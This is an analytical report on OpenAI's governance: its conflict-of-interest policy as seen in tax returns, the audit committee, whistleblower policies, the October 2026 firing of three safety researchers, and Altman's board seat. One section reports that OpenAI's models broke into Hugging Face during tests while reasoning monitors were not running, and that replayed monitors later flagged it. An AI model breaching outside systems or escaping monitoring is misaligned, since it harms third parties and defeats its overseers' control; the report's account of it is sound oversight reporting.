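OpenAI's tax returns contain the best public evidence of how its conflict-of-interest policy changed. Siviq, a website with data from charities' filings, reproduces OpenAI's answers about the policy for 2020. OpenAI gave nearly identical answers for 2021, but with a different officer in charge of reminders.

| Tax year | How OpenAI said it monitored the policy | Public access to the policy |
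|---|---|---|
| 2020 | The chief operating officer reminded directors and officers of it yearly and answered questions | On request |
| 2021 | The secretary did the same | On request |
| 2023 | The secretary did the same | None "except as required by law" |
| 2024 | Directors and officers confirmed their compliance and completed a disclosure form yearly; the audit committee oversaw the process | None "except as required by law" |

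OpenAI announced a stronger policy in March 2024 but did not explain how it was stronger. The returns suggest that at least part of the change was to replace a yearly reminder with a form and a committee. This is an improvement because a signed form gives the board something to check, and an insider who leaves out a holding can no longer claim that nobody asked about it.

However, the disclosure form may be older than the 2024 description implies. On its Form 990 for 2023, OpenAI also answered "Yes" to whether it required directors and officers to disclose potential conflicts every year, and whether it regularly monitored and enforced the policy. Altman signed that return in November 2024. Yet according to the Journal, directors felt in 2023 that they could not assess how Altman might gain from OpenAI's deals. Perhaps OpenAI required disclosure but did not get enough of it. The only enforcement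 it described for that year was the secretary's reminder.

The yes-or-no answers on OpenAI's tax returns are fairly weak evidence. For both 2023 and 2024, OpenAI answered "Yes" when asked whether it had followed a written policy for evaluating joint ventures. But it explained at the back of each return that it had no written joint venture policy for its own subsidiaries, and listed other safeguards.

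OpenAI's 2024 description of the policy says directors and officers must disclose "any potential conflicts of interest", not everything they own. If the form follows this wording, insiders make the first judgement about which of their interests could be a conflict. That is easy for a director with three investments, but someone with hundreds would need to know which of those companies OpenAI was thinking of buying from, selling to or investing in, and would have to update the disclosure as OpenAI's plans changed.

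OpenAI has still not said whether the policy covers relatives' holdings or negotiations, or how large a stake must be for the policy to apply. However, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) allows officers, employees and other workers to report violations of the conflict policy.

### The audit committee

OpenAI's March 2024 announcement did not mention an audit committee. According to Warren and Trahan, the Journal reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had set one up after Altman's return and adopted a new conflicts policy. In April 2026 the Journal described the committee's job as reviewing potential conflicts of directors and officers, including Altman. The House Oversight Committee (2026) quoted that description when it asked OpenAI for all its conflict policies since 2015.

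OpenAI's 2024 return broadly confirms the reporting, but in more cautious wording. According to OpenAI, the committee is "responsible for overseeing the administration" of the policy. That could mean that members examine each deal in which a director or officer has a stake, or that a company lawyer examines the deals and gives the committee a summary once a year. The second arrangement would be much weaker, because the lawyer might work for the executive whose deals are under review.

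OpenAI says the committee consists solely of independent directors, but the return does not name them. OpenAI counted eight of its nine directors at the end of 2024 as independent under the form's test. Those eight may be willing to question Altman, but he has some say in whether they stay on the board, because the members elect the directors and he has been a member since he rejoined the board. He has only one vote of many, so this matters less than whether the committee sees his full list of investments.

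OpenAI has also not explained publicly how its two audit committees have divided the work since the restructuring. The audit committee in the tax returns belongs to the nonprofit, while the California memorandum requires the company to have its own Audit & Risk committee. The company makes the deals that could benefit Altman's startups, so its committee would be the natural one to review them.

### The policy that the public could once request

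In January 2024, two months before the reforms, Wired reported that OpenAI had stopped releasing documents it used to offer the public. DailyAI's summary of the report quoted an earlier statement in which OpenAI offered to show its governing documents, accounts and conflict-of-interest rules to anyone who asked. OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told Wired that the company had changed the practice in 2022 and now followed the industry norm of not distributing internal documents, according to Contxto's *OpenAI Reverses Transparency Pledge, Denies Access to Key Documents* (2024).

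The tax returns support Wired's report. On Form 990, a charity states whether and how it makes its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements available. For 2020 and 2021, OpenAI wrote "Documents available upon request." In its 2023 return, filed after Wired's story, it said that no documents were available "except as required by law".

The promise was a short answer on a tax form, but it was clear enough, and Wired seems right that OpenAI stopped keeping it. Breaking it was probably legal. US law requires charities to show the public their tax returns and their application for tax-exempt status, but not their current conflict policy. OpenAI applied for its exemption in September 2016, according to its California charity registration (OpenAI, 2017). If it attached a conflict policy to the application, the public should be able to inspect that early version,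 though it would not show what the board changed in 2024.

### Should the policy be public?

OpenAI has some good reasons for keeping parts of the system private. Disclosure forms contain details of executives' finances and possibly their families'. Records of individual decisions may contain prices that a supplier does not want its other customers to see. Executives might also disclose less if they expected their answers to be published.

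These reasons apply to the completed forms and the records of decisions, not to the policy itself. A rule such as "officers must declare stakes above 1%" contains no private information or prices. Publishing the policy would not help executives find loopholes, because they already have it. Felix's appeal to industry practice is also weaker than it sounds, because the New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to publish a code of conduct that covers conflicts of interest, so many of the largest technology companies already do this. A more plausible worry is that a published policy would give critics and plaintiffs a standard to hold OpenAI to. That would be a disadvantage for OpenAI, but it is much of the reason others would want the policy published.

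Without the policy's text, outsiders cannot tell whether Altman complied with it in the dispute over Helion, a nuclear fusion startup in which he has a large stake. He took no part in OpenAI's formal decision on whether to invest, yet he pushed for the investment, according to the Journal's reporting in Business Today. He may have followed the policy if it covers only votes, but he may have broken it if it also covers proposals and negotiations.

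On balance, there is a strong case for publishing the policy but not for publishing the forms. OpenAI could also publish a yearly list of deals with companies in which directors or officers have significant stakes. The list could name the directors who approved each deal and leave out the prices.

### Recusal with hundreds of holdings

Recusal suits an executive with a few outside investments, because colleagues can remember what they are, conflicts seldom come up, and the executive can miss an occasional meeting without much harm. It suits Altman less well because he has stakes in hundreds of startups, some of which have made deals with OpenAI.

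A check that works well enough for an executive with five holdings can fail regularly for one with 400. Suppose each holding has a 2% chance per year of coming up in a deal with the executive's company, and the company's checks catch 95% of conflicts. Five holdings would produce a conflict about once every ten years, and the company would miss one about every 200 years. With 400 holdings, there would be about eight conflicts a year, and the company would miss one about every two and a half years. These numbers are invented, and the real figures for OpenAI could be much higher or lower.

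Better record-keeping could reduce these misses, but it would not help with decisions that involve no other party. If OpenAI doubled its spending on data centres, many energy and chip startups might become more valuable without signing anything. Altman cannot recuse himself from OpenAI's overall strategy and remain its chief executive. Warren and Trahan made a similar argument about safety, writing that Altman's position on both sides of deals may strengthen his incentive to release products as quickly as possible. They did not show that this had happened, and a chief executive may want fast releases for many other reasons.

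Defenders of recusal have a good reply, at least to the point about numbers. Someone with hundreds of small stakes has little to gain from any one deal. Suppose OpenAI overpaid a startup by $5 million and Altman owned 1% of it. His share of the overpayment would be $50,000, and Warren and Trahan cite an estimate that his investments were worth at least $2.8 billion in 2024. He seems very unlikely to risk his job for that. A sensible policy would therefore set a threshold and concentrate on the largest stakes, much as section 144 covers only material interests.

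The usual alternatives also have drawbacks. Startup shares are hard to sell quickly at a good price. A blind trust, in which a manager runs the investments without telling the owner, works poorly for startup shares because the owner knows which shares went in and the manager may be unable to sell them. An executive's investments can also bring useful contacts and early knowledge of new technology.

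This reply is convincing for Altman's small holdings but not for his large ones. According to Business Today, a significant part of his net worth is in Helion, so a single deal could matter a lot to him. For stakes of that size, a board could require him to sell, or it could appoint outside negotiators who report only to the audit committee. It could also bar him from buying into companies likely to supply OpenAI. None of these measures would require him to give up hundreds of minor investments.

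Boards of public companies typically restrict top executives' outside investments and pay them partly in shares, so that they gain mainly when the company does well. Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, so he lacks that incentive. Giving him shares would strengthen his interest in OpenAI's profits, which might reduce the influence of his other investments but could also draw him away from the nonprofit's mission.

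In August 2024 Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI for its new policy and for a list of the audit committee's investigations into Altman's conflicts. They also asked whether anyone had required him to sell holdings or recuse himself. Recusals have since become public, but OpenAI does not seem to have said whether it ever required him to sell anything.

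## The whistleblower hotline and what happened to people who raised concerns

A conflict-of-interest form contains only what an executive writes on it, and colleagues sometimes know more. In the earlier example, a chief executive owns 8% of a cooling startup. An engineer comparing suppliers might hear about the stake from the startup's staff and notice that nobody at the AI company has mentioned it. The engineer could tell a manager, but that manager may report to the chief executive. Whistleblower hotlines are meant to let employees report such concerns without going through their managers.

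### How an anonymous hotline works

A company usually hires an outside firm to run the phone line and web form, so that the company never holds the reporter's phone number or network address. The reporter receives a case number and a password, which they can use to answer investigators' questions through the system without giving a name. Without these answers, many reports would be too vague to investigate.

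The contents of an anonymous report can still identify its author. If only four people worked on a cooling contract, the chief executive could probably guess which of them complained about it. Companies can reduce this risk by limiting who reads the reports and forbidding anyone to try to identify the author.

Deciding who should investigate is harder. A compliance team can easily look into a padded expense claim, but it will struggle with a complaint about the executive who sets its budget. US law partly addresses this for companies with listed shares. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes the audit committee, whose members must be independent directors, responsible for procedures to handle complaints about accounting and auditing. Employees must be able to complain confidentially and anonymously. Staff can still do the daily work, but managers cannot redesign or close the system on their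 own. The act also bars listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud on shareholders.

OpenAI is not a publicly traded company, so it does not yet have to follow the audit-committee rule. The rule is also a narrow benchmark for an AI company, because it would not help an employee who thought a model was dangerous but had no complaint about accounting.

### Contracts that discouraged criticism

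In March 2024 OpenAI promised an anonymous whistleblower hotline for all employees and contractors. OpenAI (2026) later dated the hotline's introduction to April 2024, so at least this measure was still a plan when it was announced. The hotline, called the Integrity Line, is open 24 hours a day.

About a month after the hotline opened, a dispute broke out over OpenAI's exit agreements. Warren and Trahan wrote that OpenAI had routinely included clauses that barred employees from criticising it "for the rest of their lives". Other provisions allowed it to cancel vested equity, so former employees who criticised OpenAI publicly risked losing a stake in the company that they had already earned. The hotline didn't help with this, because it carried reports to OpenAI, while the clauses restricted what people could say to others.

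On 4 June 2024, 13 people published an open letter asking AI companies for a "right to warn". Most were former OpenAI employees, four were current employees who signed anonymously, and two worked or had worked for Google DeepMind, according to a news report on the podcast site Podbean. They made four demands, which TechRepublic and The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI* summarised:

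- Companies should not ban criticism of their handling of risks, or enforce existing bans.
- Staff should have a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and independent organisations.
- Companies should support open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
- Companies should not retaliate against people who go public after internal routes have failed.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", as well as question-and-answer sessions with the board and office hours with its leaders. This met only part of the second demand, because the signatories wanted a channel that reached directors and regulators, and the hotline sent reports to OpenAI's own staff.

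The next complaint went to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had written to the SEC, alleging that OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements were illegally restrictive. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they alleged that workers could face penalties for taking concerns to federal regulators, and that OpenAI made workers waive their right to whistleblower payments. The SEC pays people whose information leads to large penalties, so a waiver would remove one of the main reasons to risk coming forward.

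US Senator Chuck Grassley obtained a copy of the letter and wrote to Altman on 1 August. Grassley (2024) was concerned that the agreements "may be stifling your employees from making protected disclosures". He also cited a report that OpenAI had hurried through safety tests of its GPT-4 Omni model to meet a May release date, despite employees' concerns. OpenAI had already denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

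An OpenAI spokesperson told the Post that the company had removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. Around the start of August, Altman wrote that OpenAI had also removed the provisions for cancelling vested equity, according to a report that CapEdge reposted. In October, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which named the SEC among the agencies that staff were free to contact. Outside pressure seems to have contributed more to these changes than the hotline did, although nobody outside OpenAI knows what employees reported through it.

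OpenAI was the first leading AI developer to publish such a policy, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that advises AI company insiders. More than a year later, xAI and Anthropic still kept their policies private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer questions on the subject, according to a survey in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Anthropic has since published a policy on breaches of its own safety rules.

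### The policy of January 2026, clause by clause

On 12 January 2026, OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one (OpenAI, 2026). The new policy applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI, and it separates two kinds of report.

"Misconduct" means breaking the law or OpenAI's policies, or endangering health and safety at work. OpenAI's examples include conflicts of interest ("self-dealing, undisclosed activities, or relationships"), so the engineer's report about the cooling startup would qualify. An "AI Safety Concern" is a good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, even if no one has broken a rule.

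OpenAI forbids retaliation and defines it broadly, to include isolating a colleague as well as demotion or dismissal. People who report concerns must reasonably believe what they report, but they do not have to be right. Anyone who retaliates may lose their job.

Staff may take concerns to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling OpenAI first. The policy lists the California attorney general's whistleblower hotline as an example.

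Someone can report misconduct to a manager, Compliance, Human Resources, Legal, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages. OpenAI prefers that people raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions at work, but they can also go to Compliance or the Integrity Line.

OpenAI says it has "no way to access the metadata" of anonymous reports. The October 2024 policy also prohibited staff from trying to find out who had made one. OpenAI left that sentence out of the new version, which is a pity because the facts in a report can identify its author as easily as metadata can.

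OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It checks the proposed investigators for conflicts of interest, then gathers documents and interviews the people involved. The investigator reports to "the appropriate manager" to decide the outcome and any discipline. The person who made the report should get an update within 30 days. In cases such as harassment or retaliation, OpenAI may check on that person 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation.

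Compliance handles safety concerns without a formal investigation. It checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may then close the matter or send it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body) or the SSC.

The board's role is the weakest part of these procedures. OpenAI "may" notify its audit committee of serious misconduct, but the policy does not specify when it must, or whether the nonprofit's audit committee or the company's would be notified. The 2024 version was slightly firmer, since OpenAI wrote then that it had a process for sending certain categories of concern directly to the committee.

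The engineer's report about the chief executive's stake in the cooling startup would go to Compliance. The "appropriate manager" of a chief executive is presumably the board, but OpenAI does not say so. An engineer who doubted that Compliance would pass the report on could not tell from the policy how to contact a director directly.

AIWI had reviewed the earlier policy and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. It judged that the new policy at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI had told AIWI that it was already revising the policy, so the recommendations may not have caused the changes. AIWI still found no right of appeal, no published figures on how the system performs, and no clear sign that Compliance is independent of the executives it might investigate.

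AIWI also warned that promises in a company policy are often not enforceable in court. Most US employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, and their contracts usually preserve that power. AIWI cited research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. Most people probably complain inside the company first, so the figure is less alarming than it looks, but it does mean that an internal hotline is not automatically the safe option.

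### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, eleven days before OpenAI's new policy. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at advanced AI developers when they report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

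The law protects reports to the attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people at the company who have authority over the employee or the power to address the problem. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports.

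| | Audit-committee rule for listed companies | SB 53 | OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report anonymously | Employees | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Anyone who works for OpenAI |
| Subject | Accounting and auditing | Catastrophic risks and violations of the act | Any misconduct or AI safety concern |
| When directors hear | The committee sets the procedures | At least every quarter | When staff think it appropriate |
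| Updates to the reporter | None required | Monthly | Within 30 days, then at the end |
| Complaints about senior leaders | Independent directors oversee the system | Separate handling | No separate route |

OpenAI's channel is open to more people and covers more subjects than either law requires. But AIWI found that the policy does not commit OpenAI to four of SB 53's requirements: monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, notice to employees of their rights under the act, and separate handling of complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI must meet these requirements even if its policy omits them, and it may be doing so. The omission matters mainly to employees, who would not learn from the policy that directors should see their reports every three months.

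### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. The New York Times reported the exchange, and members of Congress cited it in a letter described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026).

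Later disclosures suggest that the two employees were right. Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI acknowledging that its monitors of models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". In October OpenAI replayed the events with new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI built those monitors knowing what had happened, so the replay probably makes them look better than they are, but even a much shorter warning would have been useful.

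The employees spoke directly to executives, as OpenAI's policy encourages for safety concerns. Using the Integrity Line might not have changed the outcome. Compliance would have asked whether the right people were deciding with enough information, and could have concluded that they were, since the executives had heard and answered the warning. Compliance could also have sent the concern to the SSC, which oversees safety incidents, but the policy left that choice to Compliance. For a safety disagreement with executives, a guaranteed route to the SSC would be much more useful than anonymity.

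### The dismissals of October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff members: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator of AI models that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager.

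OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," it wrote in the statement quoted by BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026). OpenAI did not publish the specific violations.

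The researchers gave their side in social media posts and in an open letter of 8 October to the SSC and two other OpenAI bodies. The letter, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denies that they engaged with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. It also denies that they were the source of a leak to The Information, a technology news site, about a model design that would be harder to monitor. Their individual accounts differ:

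- Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
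- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. He said board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Balesni believes OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", but their accounts do not establish that. Wang's explanation, for instance, concerns an email account, not a safety warning. OpenAI's explanation is also hard to assess because it lacks details. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not link it to METR or the Hugging Face incident, which leaves Korbak's account unanswered.

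Later reporting slightly strengthened OpenAI's case. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly dismissed the researchers after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI's policy says misconduct includes using unapproved communication channels and making unauthorised disclosures to third parties, so the chats could have broken its rules even if the researchers had good motives.

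The disappearing messages may also have an innocent explanation. Many people use them for ordinary privacy. Redwood had carried out an independent assessment of the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI cited in a reply to Congress, as Casar noted, so some contact with Greenblatt may have been part of the job. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Because the messages disappeared, both sides will have difficulty proving what they contained.

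Korbak and colleagues also wrote in their letter that rumours inside OpenAI included an allegation about a shared board-level memo, and that nobody had put this allegation to them. OpenAI's policy promises to interview the people involved and treat the subjects of a report fairly. OpenAI seems to have skipped the interview if the memo contributed to the decision, though there was nothing to answer if the allegation was only a rumour.

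### Why the hotline did not cover these conversations

The hotline covers reports made inside OpenAI, and the policy separately protects reports to government authorities. Neither these protections nor SB 53 cover conversations with METR, Redwood or a journalist. OpenAI's January 2026 notice similarly distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which current and former staff still may not do unless the law protects the disclosure.

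In EU countries where OpenAI has at least 50 employees, the policy recognises that the law may protect someone who goes public in limited circumstances, such as when an internal report has brought no action in the time allowed or when the danger is imminent. The policy gives no such assurance to researchers in San Francisco.

A company has good reasons to restrict outside contact. Information about a model's weaknesses could help criminals, and a well-meaning researcher may misjudge what is safe to share. But outside evaluators cannot do their work unless someone at the company talks to them, and the fired researchers wrote that OpenAI was still developing its internal rules during the Hugging Face investigation. Someone in Korbak's position needed whistleblower protection less than clear permission to talk to evaluators.

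None of the three has publicly said they used the Integrity Line, so their dismissals are not evidence that OpenAI punishes people who do. The dismissals could still discourage others from using it. AIWI advises insiders to look at how a company has treated colleagues who spoke up, and the researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. But by the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees signed the Pacing the Frontier petition, which suggests open disagreement had been fairly common. OpenAI also praised the three for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas".

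### The letter from House Democrats

On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the dismissals, separately from the House Oversight Committee's inquiry into conflicts of interest. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep a pause on OpenAI's most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

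The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers". That label doesn't quite fit the researchers' defence that they were doing authorised work and disclosed nothing confidential. The question about other dismissals may be more revealing, because a pattern would be much stronger evidence than three disputed cases.

The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. OpenAI does not seem to have published an answer by early December, though it may have replied privately. It had answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August, largely by pointing to a conference presentation, a blog post and reports that were already public. The lawmakers said that answer left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring.

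The fired researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or to limit what outside evaluators could see. OpenAI has not ended that work. In mid-November it announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, agreements with METR and three other organisations to work inside the company. The four organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The researchers had also asked OpenAI to set out clear rules on how employees may work with such organisations, but it does not seem to have published any.

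## Altman's return as a director

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has sat on its board since March 2024, so an employee who reported him to the board for hiding an investment would be reporting him to a group that includes him. Chief executives often sit on the boards that supervise them, and companies have standard ways to limit the awkwardness. Altman's case is unusual because he regained his seat only 16 weeks after an earlier board removed him, citing a lack of candour.

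### What a board seat adds

A chief executive who is not a director runs the business and reports to the board, but attends its meetings by invitation and can be asked to leave at any time. A director has a right to attend, hears the other directors' arguments, and has one vote. At OpenAI's nonprofit, directors also vote on who else sits on the board.

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law also lets a director inspect the corporation's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the role. This right is more useful to outside directors than to a chief executive, who can already see most of the company's information. The main exception is material that the other directors would rather keep from the chief executive, such as legal advice on whether to fire him. Delaware courts generally treat legal advice to the board as advice to every director, but the board can withhold it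 from one of them if it openly sets up a committee to handle the matter, or once that director is clearly in dispute with the company.

Altman was off the board throughout WilmerHale's review of his firing and rejoined on the day OpenAI announced the result. If he had been a director during the review, he would have had a stronger claim to see the lawyers' advice, although the committee overseeing the review might still have been able to withhold it. Now that he is a director again, the board will probably need a similar committee if it ever investigates one of his investments.

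### How boards keep some distance

Many boards choose someone other than the chief executive as chair. The chair sets the agenda and runs the meetings, so a chief executive who holds both jobs can influence which problems the directors discuss. Taylor has chaired OpenAI's board since November 2023. The previous chair, Brockman, was also OpenAI's president, so Taylor is a clear improvement, even though his own startup has ties to OpenAI.

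Boards also hold sessions without management, where directors can compare what the chief executive has told each of them. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to hold these sessions regularly, so that asking for one does not look like a move against management. OpenAI does not seem to have said whether its boards hold them. In 2023 its directors relied on private conversations instead. Toner testified that the decision to fire Altman began partly with concerns Sutskever confided, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026).

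OpenAI also uses independent committees, a common practice. Altman left the Safety and Security Committee in September 2024, and the nonprofit's audit committee excludes him too.

### Who can remove him

Altman returned as chief executive in November 2023 but did not regain his board seat, and for just over three months OpenAI's board consisted entirely of outsiders. OpenAI announced his return to the board without giving a reason, in one sentence of its post about the three new directors. Since the October 2025 restructuring, he has sat on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company.

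| Altman's post | Who can remove him | Vote needed |
|---|---|---|
| Director of the nonprofit | The nonprofit's members, who are its directors | A majority under Delaware's default rule, or six of eleven; OpenAI's own rules may differ |
| Director of the company | The nonprofit, at any time | Not public |
| Director of the company | The company's shareholders | Two-thirds |
| Chief executive of the company | The company's board | Normally a majority, or five of nine |

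If a simple majority is enough, Altman's own vote does little to block a measure he opposes. The nonprofit's eleven directors need six votes to pass one, and ten directors without him would also need six. The company's board needs five votes with or without him, and the seven-member board of March 2024 needed four either way. His vote would matter mainly if the other directors split evenly.

Altman's seat mattered more in November 2023. The three outside directors were half of a board of six, so they needed Sutskever, an employee, to reach a majority of four. If Altman had not been a director, the board would have had five members, and the three could have fired him by themselves.

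Even so, the directors had enough votes to remove Altman in 2023, and he was back within a week because nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. A future board would also have to worry about staff leaving, whatever its rules are.

### A small salary and no direct shares

Altman's reported salary for 2024 was $66,000. Warren and Trahan cited an estimate that his investments were worth at least $2.8 billion that year. A 1% gain on $2.8 billion would be $28 million, more than 400 times his annual salary.

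Altman has repeatedly said he has no direct stake in OpenAI. In court in May 2026, he confirmed an indirect stake through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he ran when he co-founded OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The size of this stake does not seem to be public. OpenAI has described Y Combinator's original investment as small, but OpenAI was valued at $852 billion by the time of the trial, so even a 0.001% stake would have been worth about $8.5 million.

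In September 2024, news outlets reported that OpenAI was discussing giving Altman a stake of about 7%, which would have been worth around $10 billion at the valuation the company was then seeking. Taylor confirmed that the board had discussed equity for Altman, but said it had considered no specific figures and made no decision. Altman received no shares in the restructuring a year later.

Altman's lack of shares can be seen as a protection. If OpenAI delayed a profitable model for safety reasons, a chief executive with a 7% stake could lose a lot of money, whereas Altman would lose little directly. OpenAI's 2019 recusal rule for directors followed the same logic. Altman also testified that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million when it started, and later gave employees equity interests worth "a multiple of that". This is some evidence that he did not join OpenAI mainly for the money.

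But if Altman earns almost nothing from OpenAI, his wealth depends on other companies, including some that do business with OpenAI. If he owned 10% of a supplier and no shares in OpenAI, he would gain $10 million when OpenAI overpaid that supplier by $100 million. If he also owned 7% of OpenAI, he would bear $7 million of its loss and gain only $3 million. Roughly speaking, an overpayment benefits him whenever he owns a larger percentage of the supplier than of OpenAI.

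This calculation leaves out taxes and any rise in the supplier's share price from a contract with OpenAI, but it suggests that a 7% stake would weaken his incentive to favour his own companies without removing it. The stake, worth $10 billion, would also give him a reason to want OpenAI to grow quickly, which seems worse for decisions about safety. Requiring him to sell his largest outside holdings would address the supplier problem without creating that new incentive.

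Outsiders may eventually get firmer figures on Altman's pay and any shares he owns in OpenAI. In June 2026 the company said it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the registration statement a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). A public version would have to disclose both.

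### Should he have got the seat back?

Nearly all large US listed companies have their chief executive on the board, so leaving Altman off permanently would have been unusual. Staff, investors and customers might also have taken it as a sign that the directors still didn't trust him. After the events of November 2023, OpenAI had good reason to want its board and chief executive to look united.

Altman was already accountable for the strategy as chief executive, because Delaware's courts hold that senior officers owe a corporation the same duties of care and loyalty as directors do. This weakens another argument for his seat, that it makes him share responsibility for the strategy. The seat does make it harder for him to blame directors who did not understand the business if a plan he voted for fails.

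The objection is that Altman joined the board that supervises him, which relies on his candor, after the old board had said he was not consistently candid with it. Directors may be slower to question a deal when the chief executive is sitting opposite them and will vote on whether they keep their seats. WilmerHale found that his conduct "did not mandate removal," but conduct that doesn't require dismissal might still be a good reason to wait a year before making someone a director.

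As a compromise, Altman could have attended board meetings as a nonvoting observer, as Microsoft's representative did at the time. The board could then have drawn on his knowledge of the business and still asked him to leave the room. OpenAI has not said whether it considered this.

Since October 2025, the case has been different for each of Altman's two board seats. His seat on the company's board is ordinary, but the nonprofit's board exists largely to supervise the company he runs. Many charities let their chief executive attend board meetings without a vote, and Altman is not even the nonprofit's chief executive. The nonprofit's directors could let him attend their meetings without a vote, and he would keep his vote on the company's board.

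### Musk's attempt to have him removed

In April 2026 Elon Musk asked a federal court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, left its board in 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. His lawsuit, filed in 2024, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit's mission in order to enrich themselves.

Three weeks before the trial, Musk's lawyers asked for Altman to be removed as a director, and for Altman and Brockman to be removed as officers of the company, in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026). They wrote that courts commonly remove a charity's directors and officers who fail to carry out its mission. If Musk won, Altman was to give the nonprofit "all equity and other personal financial benefits", according to Law360's *Musk Wants Altman Out, Not To Boost 'Himself Personally'* (2026).

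In a reply three days later, OpenAI (2026) objected that Musk had never asked for this before and had no evidence to support it. It also argued that he had no right to ask. Under section 5223 of the California Corporations Code, only a director, a minimum number of members or the attorney general can seek a director's removal in court, and Musk was none of these. OpenAI seems to have had the stronger argument on this point, because California's attorney general had brought both cases Musk cited.

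By the same reasoning, a single director could ask a court to remove Altman even if the rest of the board supported him, and so could Attorney General Bonta. Neither is known to have tried. The nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so a court might apply that state's narrower rules instead.

### What Altman said about candour

Altman testified on 12 May 2026 that he "was not trying to deceive the Board" and felt bad about the "misunderstandings" that led to his firing, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Under cross-examination, he said that he and the directors had lost trust in each other and had disagreed sharply. WilmerHale had described the firing in nearly the same terms two years earlier.

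Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied. When Molo asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*).

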